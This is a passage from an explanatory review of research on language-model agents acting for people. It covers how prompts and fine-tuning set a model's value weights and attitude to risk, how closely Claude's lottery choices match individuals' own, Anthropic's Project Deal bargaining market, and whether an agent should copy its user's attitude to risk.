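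One of the three kinds of pressure backfired with the trained Llama. Telling it that competitors had chosen A raised its average chance of choosing B from 89% to 96%. In a related result, when Zhang and colleagues told ten models that delay would cause systemic failure and demanded an immediate choice, all ten gave security a higher priority. Urgency may be a poor way to persuade a model to accept more risk.

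Unlike Park, Zhang and colleagues also gave models direct instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed entirely by one supreme value, and repeated this for ten values. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 tests, even though GPT-5.2 had ranked power ninth and pleasure last by default. A separate test covered all ten models. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, arguing for the value's side of a dilemma raised its priority, and arguing for the other side lowered it.

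These tests used another model to score what the models wrote, and the instructions were extreme. A company is more likely to want slightly more weight on cost than to put cost above everything else. Even so, the results make it unlikely that Park's models were unable to apply other weights. Park's evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that these models have strong defaults that vague pressure often fails to shift. The models were also small, so larger models from the same companies might behave differently.

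### Setting the weights

Foster and Rawski tested whether a company can set a model's value weights by describing itself to the model. They told their AI manager that it worked for a profit-making firm, a non-profit or a firm that valued everyone's welfare equally. Its choices shifted toward the values of the firm described but did not fully match them.

They then trained three copies of the model on 10,000 problems each. In every problem, the preferred answer was the best option under a target formula and the rejected answer was a random alternative. The general formula was

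$$U=\Bigl(\sum_k \theta_k W_k^{\rho}\Bigr)^{1/\rho},$$

where $W_k$ is the welfare of group $k$ and $\theta_k$ is its weight. When $\rho$ is 1, this is the familiar weighted sum. Lower values favour more equal outcomes.

In one example problem, the manager sets a wage, and its choice doesn't change the effects on customers or society. The last column shows which of the three target formulas favours each option.

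| Wage | Shareholders gain | Employees gain | Best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.07 | $20.29 | $4.46 | Only shareholders count |
| $8.03 | $15.64 | $9.12 | None of the three |
| $8.19 | $14.86 | $9.89 | All groups count equally, with $\rho=0.75$ |
| $11.32 | −$0.31 | $25.07 | Shareholders don't count |

Every wage divides about the same total, so the four options would tie under equal weights and simple addition. The choice depends on $\rho$ as well as on the weights. If the company told the manager only to treat everyone equally, the manager would still need to know $\rho$ to choose a wage.

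Foster and Rawski tested the trained copies on the original 1,000 problems and found that the copies followed their targets more consistently than prompted models did. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

Training had side effects, however, which Foster and Rawski found by giving the copies a personality questionnaire. The copy trained for a non-profit agreed much less with the statement that it wouldn't flatter someone to get a raise (1.98 out of 5, down from 4.82) and much more with the statement that it would like to live in an expensive neighbourhood (3.73, up from 1.06). Questionnaire answers may be weak evidence of how a model acts, but a principal who checked only the decisions used in training would not notice such changes.

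Instructions about risk usually have some effect. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B eight descriptions of a person's attitude to risk, and its choices in a foraging game followed the intended order. But *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that telling models to be risk-averse when setting a minimum price for an auction hardly changed the prices, while telling them to seek risk raised them. The models may have been cautious already, and an instruction can have little effect when a model already behaves as instructed.

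A model can also apply a stated preference to a decision it shouldn't affect. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that models bid 2.67 too little on average without instructions about risk and 4.71 too little when told to be risk-averse. Claude bid 8.40 too much when told to seek risk. The models given risk instructions had the principal's preference but applied it wrongly to the decision.

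### Acting for particular people

*Should I State or Should I Show?* provides the most direct comparison with human surrogates. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 chose between lotteries for 267 Americans. Each person first made 13 choices and wrote a description of their preferences. The researchers then compared Claude's choices in 13 new problems with the person's own.

| What Claude knew about the person | Choices that matched |
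|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The description the person wrote | 71% |
| A description Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Most of the agreement came from knowing what people in general prefer, as it did for relatives of patients. People's descriptions left out things their choices revealed, and as few as two well-chosen examples were as useful as a description. A standard economic model fitted to each person's choices matched 75% of their new choices, about the same as Claude. So Claude's own preferences probably caused few of its errors, which more likely came from how little 13 choices reveal and how inconsistently people choose.

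GPT-5.4 gave similar results, but when a person's description pointed to one lottery and their past choices to another, Claude followed the description 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Participants weren't good at judging which kind of information would serve them better. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate agent, not clearly better than chance.

The experiment reports how often Claude's choices matched a person's, but not how much value the person lost when they differed. After seeing the person's earlier choices, Claude matched 99% of choices in easy problems but only 69% in hard ones, where the average payouts were closer. Many of its errors may therefore have lost people little value, though two lotteries with similar average payouts can still differ greatly in value to someone who dislikes risk.

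Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports losses in dollars from a market in which Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without further contact with them. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20.

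Both models had the same instructions, so this loss came from a difference in ability, not in what the agents knew of their principals' wishes. People didn't seem to notice the loss. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who were represented by a different model in each of the two mixed runs, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them.

Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect once it controlled for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. Imas, Lee and Misra nevertheless found in *Agentic Interactions* that outcomes often depended more on who wrote an agent's instructions than on the information or code the agents shared. Results varied between people at least as much as when they bargained in person. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), people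 differ considerably in how well they can get an agent to pursue their goals. Asking an agent to be tough may be less useful than giving it a good price.

Bargaining experiments rarely separate disobedience from poor bargaining, but the design of *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) could. It gives the agent an offer it should accept automatically and a minimum it must never settle below, and the testers know the best outcome that respects the principal's instructions. An agent that settles below the minimum has applied the wrong weights, while one that respects the minimum but gets a poor deal has bargained badly.

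The argument about AI character requires errors that go in the same direction for every user, and some do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shoppers in over 80,000 trials and found that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges influenced their choices more than people's, often by a factor of three to ten. The pattern held for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, so switching vendors might not remove it, and sellers could profit from it whatever the shopper wanted.

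Language models may serve people with unusual tastes less well than other people. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of work on AI shoppers, cites evidence that models are especially unreliable at following uncommon preferences. An average match rate can hide this, as it can with patients' relatives.

### Whose attitude to risk an agent should adopt

Perhaps a model shouldn't always copy a user's attitude to risk, even if it could. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The mediocre restaurant takes reservations, but the chance of getting a table at the fashionable one is 50%. Nate takes the gamble and Kate doesn't. To choose for either of them, an assistant would need more information than how much they value each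 restaurant.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for an AI assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to achieve good results, and its developer should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. Human agents vary in the same way. A personal assistant mostly follows rules agreed with the client, while a lawyer also has to follow professional standards. Developers have their own reasons to set limits, since a reckless agent can harm other people and expose the company to legal claims.

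The difficulty for a proxy is learning the user's attitude to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes surveying the person or company, fitting a utility function to the answers, and training the model on choices that the function generates. A tool has to use one setting for everyone, and setting risk aversion too low does more harm than setting it too high by the same factor. In the earlier portfolio example, a client loses a quarter of the benefit of being able to buy shares if the agent is twice as risk-averse as the client, and all of it if the agent is half as risk-averse, because the agent then holds twice the ideal amount of shares.

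This favours a cautious setting when the developer doesn't know what users want. But every user who would have accepted more risk is then worse off because the model is too cautious for them, and if enough of them use the same model, its caution can also affect market prices.
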